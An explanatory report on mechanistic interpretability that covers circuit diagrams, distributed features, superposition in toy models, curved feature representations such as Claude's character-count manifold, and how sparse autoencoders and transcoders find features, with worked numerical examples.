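# Distributed features in neural networks and the limits of circuit diagrams

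## What does a circuit diagram of a neural network show?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, but the training itself sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the arithmetic does, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs improve. This produces a working program without anyone having written down how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining the network's internal computations. It often produces circuit diagrams, in which boxes stand for parts of the network (or for concepts) and arrows stand for connections between them.

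Circuit diagrams of neural networks take their name and look from electronics, so a reader may treat them as wiring plans. How far this is safe depends on what the boxes and arrows stand for, which varies widely between diagrams.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The smallest part that such a diagram normally shows is a neuron, or unit, which is a number that the program computes from other numbers. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, whose values for some photograph are 2, 1 and 3. Each input has a weight set by training, and here the weights are 0.5, 2 and −0.5. The program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. It then adds a constant called the bias. If the bias is −0.5, the total is 1. Finally, the program applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result,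 1, is the neuron's activation for that photograph. If the third input had been 6, the total would have been −0.5 and the activation 0.

A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A layer is a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation, and its activations serve as inputs to later layers. Without the nonlinear step, each output of a stack of layers would be just a weighted sum of the network's inputs.

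### Features and circuits

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image networks that makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

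A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here". Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Any pair of activations is a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a direction is an arrow on that sheet, such as (0.6, 0.8). The value of the feature with this direction is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, so activations of 3 and 4 give a value of 5, and activations of 5 and 0 give a value of 3. A single neuron is the special case in which the arrow runs along one axis. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

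*Zoom In*'s glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, meaning some of its parts and the connections among them. The nodes are neurons or directions. An edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers, and its strength is the weight between them. When the nodes are directions, the strength is how far the first direction, after being multiplied by the weight matrix, lies along the second.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative, and noted that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, made in 1839, turned out to be badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four different image networks.

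Definitions of a feature have since loosened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition includes curved shapes, because some concepts do not seem to fit a single straight direction. The survey treats "feature = direction" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

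*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit more strictly, as a causal graph whose nodes store intermediate results and whose edges are functions. The graph must give the same output as the network on every input of the task. The paper adds that such a graph always exists, since a trivial one meets this condition. Matching the output therefore cannot be enough to make a diagram an explanation, and its parts must also mean something.

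### The car detector

In some diagrams, such as the one of a car detector in *Zoom In*, the parts do seem to mean something. The detector is in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. It is a neuron in layer mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, that responds to cars even though nobody designed it to. The neuron draws on earlier features that respond to car windows and wheels.

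The circuit is readable because each of those inputs matters in a particular position. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it computes the same neuron repeatedly across the image, each time from a small patch of the previous layer. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. The car detector responds to windows near the top of the patch and wheels near the bottom.

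A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. The patch has only a top and a bottom. Windows get a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels get −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and the bias is −1. An ordinary car, with a window activation of 2 at the top and a wheel activation of 2 at the bottom, gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. An upside-down car gives −2 − 2 − 1 = −5, which ReLU makes 0. The front of a house, with windows at both heights, gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU also makes 0. Windows at the top with no wheels below give a weak activation of 1. Four weights and a bias are therefore enough to tell a car from a house, and the calculation is easy to follow.

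The car diagram shows why this approach is appealing. It has three boxes and two arrows, agrees with what people know about cars, and can be used to make predictions. Olah and colleagues stressed that such claims are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. They tested their account most thoroughly on the curve detectors in an earlier layer of the same network. They set all the weights by hand, following their own description of the algorithm, and got artificial detectors that behaved much like the learned ones. This is considerably stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, which is the main evidence in the essay for the car circuit.

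Even the simplest drawings in *Zoom In* leave things out. The main picture omits the curve detectors' "long tail of smaller connections to other features". Many of the essay's weight grids combine two successive steps of the network into one and ignore a ReLU between them. The car circuit also continues past mixed4c into the next layer, where Olah and colleagues saw the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, has since rejected that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

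### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind today's chatbots have a different layout, the transformer, and their diagrams need other parts. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a list standing for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice:

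stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

(This leaves out a rescaling step.) At the end, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that carries information between all the layers and does no processing of its own.

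The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer holds the neurons and works on each token position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, much as in the numerical example above. It then multiplies one fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream, so an activation of 2 adds the vector twice (Shone and Dunlap 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Many current models use a slightly more complicated, gated neuron, which passes one weighted sum through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*).

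Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to 1. If the shares are 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for another, the head mixes what it extracts from the two in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another set of fixed weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights that produce the shares are also fixed, but the shares depend on the text, so an arrow between two words can be thick in one sentence and missing in the next, unlike the arrows in the car detector, which are the same for every image.

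Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later part cancels it. Every layer can therefore feed every later layer directly, so a diagram can't limit its edges to adjacent layers. Elhage and colleagues calculate the strength of these direct connections by multiplying the output weights of one part by the input weights of a later part. They call the product a virtual weight, and no single stored number corresponds to it.

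Many neurons also have to share the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the same authors' count, the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

### Three kinds of diagram

Published diagrams differ in what a node represents. In the car circuit, a node is a neuron and an edge is a weight. Researchers can draw such a diagram from the stored weights without running the network, and it holds for every input. But a weight shows only how strong an influence could be. If the earlier neuron's activation is 0, even a large weight transmits nothing. A small weight can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head may have a weight of zero for a task because another head already does it.

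In other diagrams, each node is a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. An edge usually stands for a causal effect, which researchers measure by changing an activation or cutting a connection and recording how the output changes over a set of prompts that call for the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of indirect object identification, where the model has to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Component diagrams are fairly small. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 possible edges, of which circuits use only a few. But one box may contain thousands of neurons, and an arrow between two boxes doesn't show what passes along it, so the same paper also records which "channels" the components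 use for each edge.

A more recent type of diagram uses learned features as its nodes. Researchers train a second network to re-express the activations of the first using a large set of features, then trace which features led to a particular output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present the software library *circuit-tracer* for this work, describe the result as a directed graph of the features causally responsible for that output. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another on a single input. In the simplest case, if a feature has an activation of 3 and connects to a later one with strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5. A different prompt changes the activations and therefore the diagram. The feature labels are often easy to read, but they describe the second network's features and may not fit the first network.

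Circuit diagrams can combine different kinds of nodes and edges quite freely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps neurons as nodes but uses contributions as edges, for instance to trace how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), few current tools rely on neurons, and most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words.

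The choice of edge matters at least as much as the choice of node, because it determines which relations a diagram can show. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) demonstrates this. Methods that search for circuits can draw an edge only where one unit feeds another directly. The paper's method instead varies the inputs to suppress one neuron and checks how the others change, whatever layer they are in. In one small hand-built network, it found ten relations in each graph, of which four ran forward from one layer to the next, two linked neurons within the same layer, and four ran backward. A backward edge records that two neurons depend on the inputs in related ways, and no signal travels along it. Both kinds of diagram describe the network correctly, even though they look quite different.

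### What a reader brings from electronics

Someone used to reading radio schematics will assume three things about a circuit diagram of a neural network: each node has one job, each wire was put there for a purpose, and there is no influence where there is no wire. *Multi state neurons* (2025) lists similar assumptions behind circuit diagrams of the brain, namely that each unit does something simple and that inputs missing from the drawing do not overwhelm the ones it shows. Engineers design radios so that such assumptions hold, but whether they hold in a trained network has to be tested. The rest of this report covers the evidence for and against them.

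There is already reason to doubt each of them. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so it does not seem to have a single function.

Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads that make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". One set of weights links "keep" to "in" and "at", and another links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Because the two sets work separately, a single head that helps with both phrases must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. These extra connections are real and can be read off the weights, but they are a side effect of the useful ones.

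Connections missing from a circuit diagram are hard to notice because nothing on the page marks them. In *Zoom In*, the circuit for dog heads has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which meet in neurons that respond to both. The drawing omits more direct routes, mentioned in a side note, by which information about parts of the head reaches those neurons without going through either pathway.

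## How can one concept be spread over many neurons?

In a circuit diagram, no single concept can label a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, like the one in InceptionV1. One concept can also affect the activations of many neurons. Researchers call this a distributed representation, but they use the term for several different arrangements, only some of which cause problems for circuit diagrams.

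### Composition and superposition

The idea is old in both neuroscience and connectionism, which tries to model thinking with networks of simple units. As Arora and colleagues recall, Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that the concepts such a network uses need not each correspond to a single unit. Neuroscientists, meanwhile, spent decades looking for the stimulus that each brain cell responds to most. Behind this search was the "grandmother cell" theory, that particular cells stand for particular objects or people. According to *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), the field is now turning to whole populations of cells.

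The same paper tested whether people find single neurons or directions across a whole layer easier to make sense of in ResNet50, an image network. The directions were found by a method called dictionary learning. The 560 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two further images also activated it. They did better with directions than with single neurons, and the gap was widest in the deepest layers. Their choices don't prove that the network uses these directions, but removing a direction also lowered the network's score for an image more than removing a neuron did.

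In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two ways that directions across neurons can arise, composition and superposition, using an example from Simon Thorpe. In the example, on–off neurons have to represent coloured shapes. There are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen possible objects.

The simplest code gives each of the sixteen objects its own neuron. This is wasteful, but the code can represent any set of objects at once, and a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles.

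Composition uses one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a red circle switches on two. This can lose information about which colour goes with which shape. A red circle beside a blue square switches on the same four neurons as a blue circle beside a red square. A later neuron also can't single out black circles and white triangles, because whatever its weights, its weighted sums for those two objects add up to the same number as those for a black triangle and a white circle.

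In the most extreme form of superposition, each of the sixteen objects has its own binary number, which takes only four neurons. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, showing both at once gives 0111, which stands for a third object. When the numbering is arbitrary, most of the colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of the neurons.

Composition still allows one box per concept. A red circle uses two boxes, one for "red" and one for "circle". With superposition, however, no neuron can be labeled "red".

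Olah points out a tradeoff between how many features a set of neurons can represent and how freely those features can combine. A set of m on–off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so there can be no more features than neurons. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m features. Real features are probably somewhere in between, with many possible but few present at once. The combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features.

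A concept can also spread over several neurons simply because its direction doesn't line up with any one of them. Suppose two features have the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If both features have the value 5, the two neurons have activations of 7 and 1. Projecting these activations onto the first direction gives 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, and onto the second 5.6 − 0.6 = 5. Each neuron responds to both features, but both values can be recovered exactly because there are as many dimensions as features. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

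### Two features in one number

To find out whether training produces superposition at all, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to understand completely. They made up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature values, and each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is less than n, and then rebuild it:

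h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. The hidden vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, and b holds the biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting important features more heavily.

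Without the ReLU, the trained network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as features are usually active. When features become sparse, it starts to store more of them than it has dimensions.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number, h. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so its weights are W = [1, −1]. If only the first is active, at 0.7, then h = 0.7. The readouts are 0.7 and −0.7, and ReLU turns the second into 0, which is correct. This encoding fails only when both features are active. If their values are equal, they cancel and both readouts are 0.

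Sparsity matters here because storing two features in superposition causes errors only when both are active. Suppose the features are equally important, each is active with probability p, and there is no bias. If the network drops one feature, the average squared error is p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. If it stores both, they are active together with probability p², and the error then also averages 1/3, so the overall average is p²/3. Superposition therefore produces a tenth as much error as dropping a feature when p = 0.1, and the same error when p = 1.

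The saving depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues note that as the two features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost completely, while a linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. They therefore define superposition relative to a stated kind of readout and tolerance for error.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of differing importance, so they could draw what it learned. When features were dense, it kept the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

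Neighbouring feature directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The table gives the readouts before the bias and the ReLU when each active feature has the value 1.

| Readout of | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1.309 | 0.191 |
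| Feature 2 | 0.309 | 1.309 | 0.618 |
| Feature 3 | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0.191 |
| Feature 4 | −0.809 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| Feature 5 | 0.309 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, but the outputs for features 2 and 5 are still 0.309. A bias of −0.309 brings those to zero as well, but it also lowers the output for feature 1 to 0.691. Lengthening all five directions can make up for that loss. The trained pentagons had both a slight negative bias and longer directions.

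When features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The bias that helped before now makes the error worse, because it reduces features 1 and 3 to zero and leaves feature 2 at about 0.31. A diagram of this moment would wrongly show feature 2 as the only active feature.

Such collisions are rare if each feature appears in few inputs. At 90% sparsity, about 80% of the inputs that contain at least one feature contain exactly one, compared with only 16% at 50% sparsity.

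The effect of interference also depends on which features are active together. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are too high, but no absent feature appears to be present. In further experiments, training tended to place features that often occur together at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that, and features that exclude each other in opposing directions. A box in a circuit diagram of such a network can still stand for one concept if it represents a direction, but its value is an estimate that other features can distort.

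Some concepts may have no box in a circuit diagram because the network does not store them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same toy model with equally important features and finds that, depending on its width and the data, the model may store only some of them in superposition and drop the rest.

### How many features fit?

The problem is usually less severe than it looks in two dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and the number of directions that overlap only slightly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

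Reading the features back is harder than finding room for them. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to n × p × log(1/p). By this measure, the limit on how many features a layer can hold is about 33 times higher if each is active on one input in a thousand instead of one in ten. Shi and colleagues add that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. With a slower search for the sparsest explanation, the width needs to grow only roughly in proportion to that number. However, a neuron in the next layer computes only a weighted sum and a simple nonlinear step.

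The toy model writes and reads each feature along the same direction, which real networks need not do. Suppose a network stores feature A along (1, 10) and feature B along (0, 1). Although these directions are less than six degrees apart, reading along (1, 0) gives exactly A, and reading along (−10, 1) gives exactly B. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's storage and readout directions can be almost perpendicular, as they are here, when some of the vectors are long, but must nearly agree when all the vectors have length near 1. A single box in a circuit diagram may therefore represent two directions, one used by the incoming arrows and the other by the outgoing arrows.

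Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition in language models mainly because these models have information about many rare things, including moderately well-known people, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons. This argument only makes superposition plausible, and whether it explains the polysemantic neurons in real networks is disputed.

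### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. To test whether superposition can help with this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 input features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the features exactly. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature, but when they were sparse, the network learned approximate solutions in which neurons served several, and it handled more features than it had neurons.

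One trick it used shows how this can make a diagram misleading. A neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), then sends half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x₂ = −1, the activation is 0.5, so output 2 correctly gets 1, but output 1 gets a stray 0.25. If x₁ = 1, the activation is 2, so output 1 correctly gets 1, but output 2 gets a stray 4. A second neuron prevents this larger error by strongly inhibiting output 2 whenever x₁ is positive. On a diagram, this inhibition would look like a rule that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, although the task contains no such rule.

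Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Anyone who labelled such a neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly would name the main feature and miss the others.

Computing with features that are spread over shared neurons still requires a minimum number of neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a layer that computes k new features, each active only when a certain pair of existing features is. The same layout must work for any list of pairs, with only the weights changing. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must hold at least about k log k bits. A layer that connects n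 neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(k log k).

Storing k features can take as few as log k neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 neurons to store and about 4,000 to compute. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their limit, so a layer of 10,000 neurons might in principle compute around ten million features, each of which would need its own box in a complete diagram of the layer.

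In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) described a less compact construction, in which a network of width d emulates a circuit about d^1.5 wide. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that Adler and Shavit get close to d² by applying a threshold after every stage. Hänni and colleagues use separate error-correction layers. In both designs, part of the network only removes interference, and its connections would appear on a diagram along with the useful ones.

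These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In a toy model from 2025, a network with one hidden layer had to compute more ReLU functions than it had hidden neurons, and at first it seemed to do so by computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it did not. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then changed the training loss from the square of each error to its fourth power, which favours many small errors over a few large ones. Ten errors of 0.5 are worse than one error of 1 when squared (2.5 against 1), but better when raised to the fourth power (0.625 against 1). The paper argues that the new network does compute in superposition. Replacing its learned weights with a simple hand-designed code raised the loss by only 10 to 20%.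 So training can produce computation in superposition, but even in a very small network, whether it does depends on how the loss weights errors.

### Features that are curves

All the features so far have been directions, where a stronger feature means the network's activations lie further along a straight line. This is useful because a neuron in the next layer can detect such a feature with a single weighted sum.

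The idea has also passed a test it could have failed. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could recover the colour of the piece on each square from the model's activations with a small nonlinear network, but not with a weighted sum. Chris Olah suggested that the model might have directions for a different set of features. Neel Nanda reports finding them in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. The model represents each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and editing the activations along these directions changed its moves.

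Other concepts are not captured well by a single direction. Like the survey by Barez and colleagues, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) accepts single directions only as a useful approximation. It calls the claim that every feature is a single direction "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

The most detailed counterexample comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. Its input does not include token lengths. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word needs ten, so the model should start a new line.

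The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far along more than one direction, even though a single weighted sum of the residual stream explains 98.5% of the count's variation. Ten learned features respond to the count, each over a certain range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

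To check that the model uses this curve, they removed the six-dimensional space from the activations. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the part of the activations that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. These results are much stronger evidence than the success of the weighted sum, which would have suggested the wrong shape.

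One advantage of a curve over a straight line is resolution. If 150 counts are evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last count's vector has to be 150 times as long as the first's. Transformers handle such large differences in length badly, partly because they rescale their activations. On a curve, the counts can be far apart while their vectors stay about equally long.

A curve also makes counts easy to compare. In a simplified version, the model represents a count of c characters as a point on a circle at an angle of 2c degrees, and a line width of w as a point at 2w degrees. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(2(w − c)°), which is largest when c equals w. If the model first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the result is largest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. Multiplying the count and width as ordinary numbers would not show how close the line is to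 its end, since it gives 42 × 50 = 2,100 near the end of a short line and 42 × 100 = 4,200 in the middle of a long one. Claude's attention heads perform a similar rotation, on a curve with extra twists that separate neighbouring counts better than a circle would.

The outputs of five attention heads in the first layer add up to a rough count of the characters so far in the line, and heads in the second layer make it more precise. Several more heads compare the count with the line width, each most sensitive at a different distance from the edge. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters, and only the summed output of several heads distinguishes these cases. No single head contains the count, so a diagram with heads as its nodes would spread it over many nodes.

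A diagram with learned features as its nodes would use ten boxes for the count. Gurnee and colleagues consider this description true but say it carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks a simple object into many pieces. The diagram would not show that the ten boxes cover neighbouring stretches of one scale. A single box containing a plain number would hide the shape that makes the comparison work. The researchers still needed the ten features to find the curve, since their earlier attempts to look for the count directly had made little progress.

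*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds curved shapes for many other concepts in language models, including days of the week, colours and temperature. Moving the activations gradually along such a curve smoothly changed the model's descriptions of a colour or a temperature. Results like these have led to a weaker form of the hypothesis that features are directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a layer's activations as a sum of nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight lines.

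Researchers can't yet predict which concepts will have a tidy shape. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves like Claude's in how three smaller models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found such curves where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Claude's character count doesn't fit this pattern, because it adds up the lengths of many tokens and still forms a clean curve.

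## How are spread-out features found?

The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a second network, which researchers had not set up to look for line lengths. The main networks of this kind are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The better these networks work, the more a reader can trust the boxes in a diagram of learned features.

### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning starts with a large collection of activation vectors, recorded while a model processes text. It searches for a list of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is roughly a sum of just a few of them. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. A sparse autoencoder approximates the answer with a single layer of simple neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023)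 considered this limited power an advantage, because a more powerful method might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which uses f to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

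loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Each row of Wₑ holds the weights that detect one feature, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction. The two b terms are biases. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total feature activation. The directions are all kept at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

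Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activations (2, 0), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 0), so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2. Feature activations of 3.2, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), but with a loss of 0.52. Without the penalty, both sets of feature activations would have zero loss, so training would not favor the first.

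The encoder is less accurate when features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1. The layer's activations are then (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. It picks the right features but gives both less than half their true value. The penalty also distorts the values. In the first example, lowering the activation from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975, even though 2 is correct. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

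### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings, because training favours polysemantic neurons when they give a lower loss. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together and each call for a different next token, and the model has one on–off neuron. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model has to split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

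"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The main autoencoder had 4,096 features. One of these responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. No neuron responded to Arabic script in this way, and the neuron most closely correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

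When the researchers removed this feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on what the model did with them. A dictionary for a second transformer, which was trained from a different random start, contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature.

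One author also rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess what a neuron represented. The features' weaker activations matched their descriptions less closely than their stronger ones did. Researchers have since trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

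### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same two parts and also keeps few features active, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. If the layer turns (2, 0) into (0, 3), an autoencoder trained on the input should return (2, 0), while a transcoder should return (0, 3). A single transcoder feature could do this by reading along (1, 0) and writing (0, 1.5) for each unit of activation. Because transcoder features replace the layer's neurons, researchers can directly calculate the connections between features in different layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders for its circuit diagrams for this reason.

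Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output there, then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

In a three-layer model, a feature in layer 1 has three output vectors, one for each layer. If its activation is 2, it adds twice each vector to the prediction for the corresponding layer. One box in a diagram can then replace a chain of similar boxes in successive layers, which makes the diagram much simpler. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations.

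Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and with up to 10 million on a smaller 18-layer model. When they replaced all of the smaller model's MLP layers with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because they included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement clearly loses much of what the MLP layers do.

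### Splitting and absorption

The size researchers choose for a dictionary affects which features they find. A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. They saw it with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, and their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 features there were many more.

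Some of these finer features reflect real differences in the model's behaviour. For example, the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token, and the digit feature makes the model less likely to predict one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters little.

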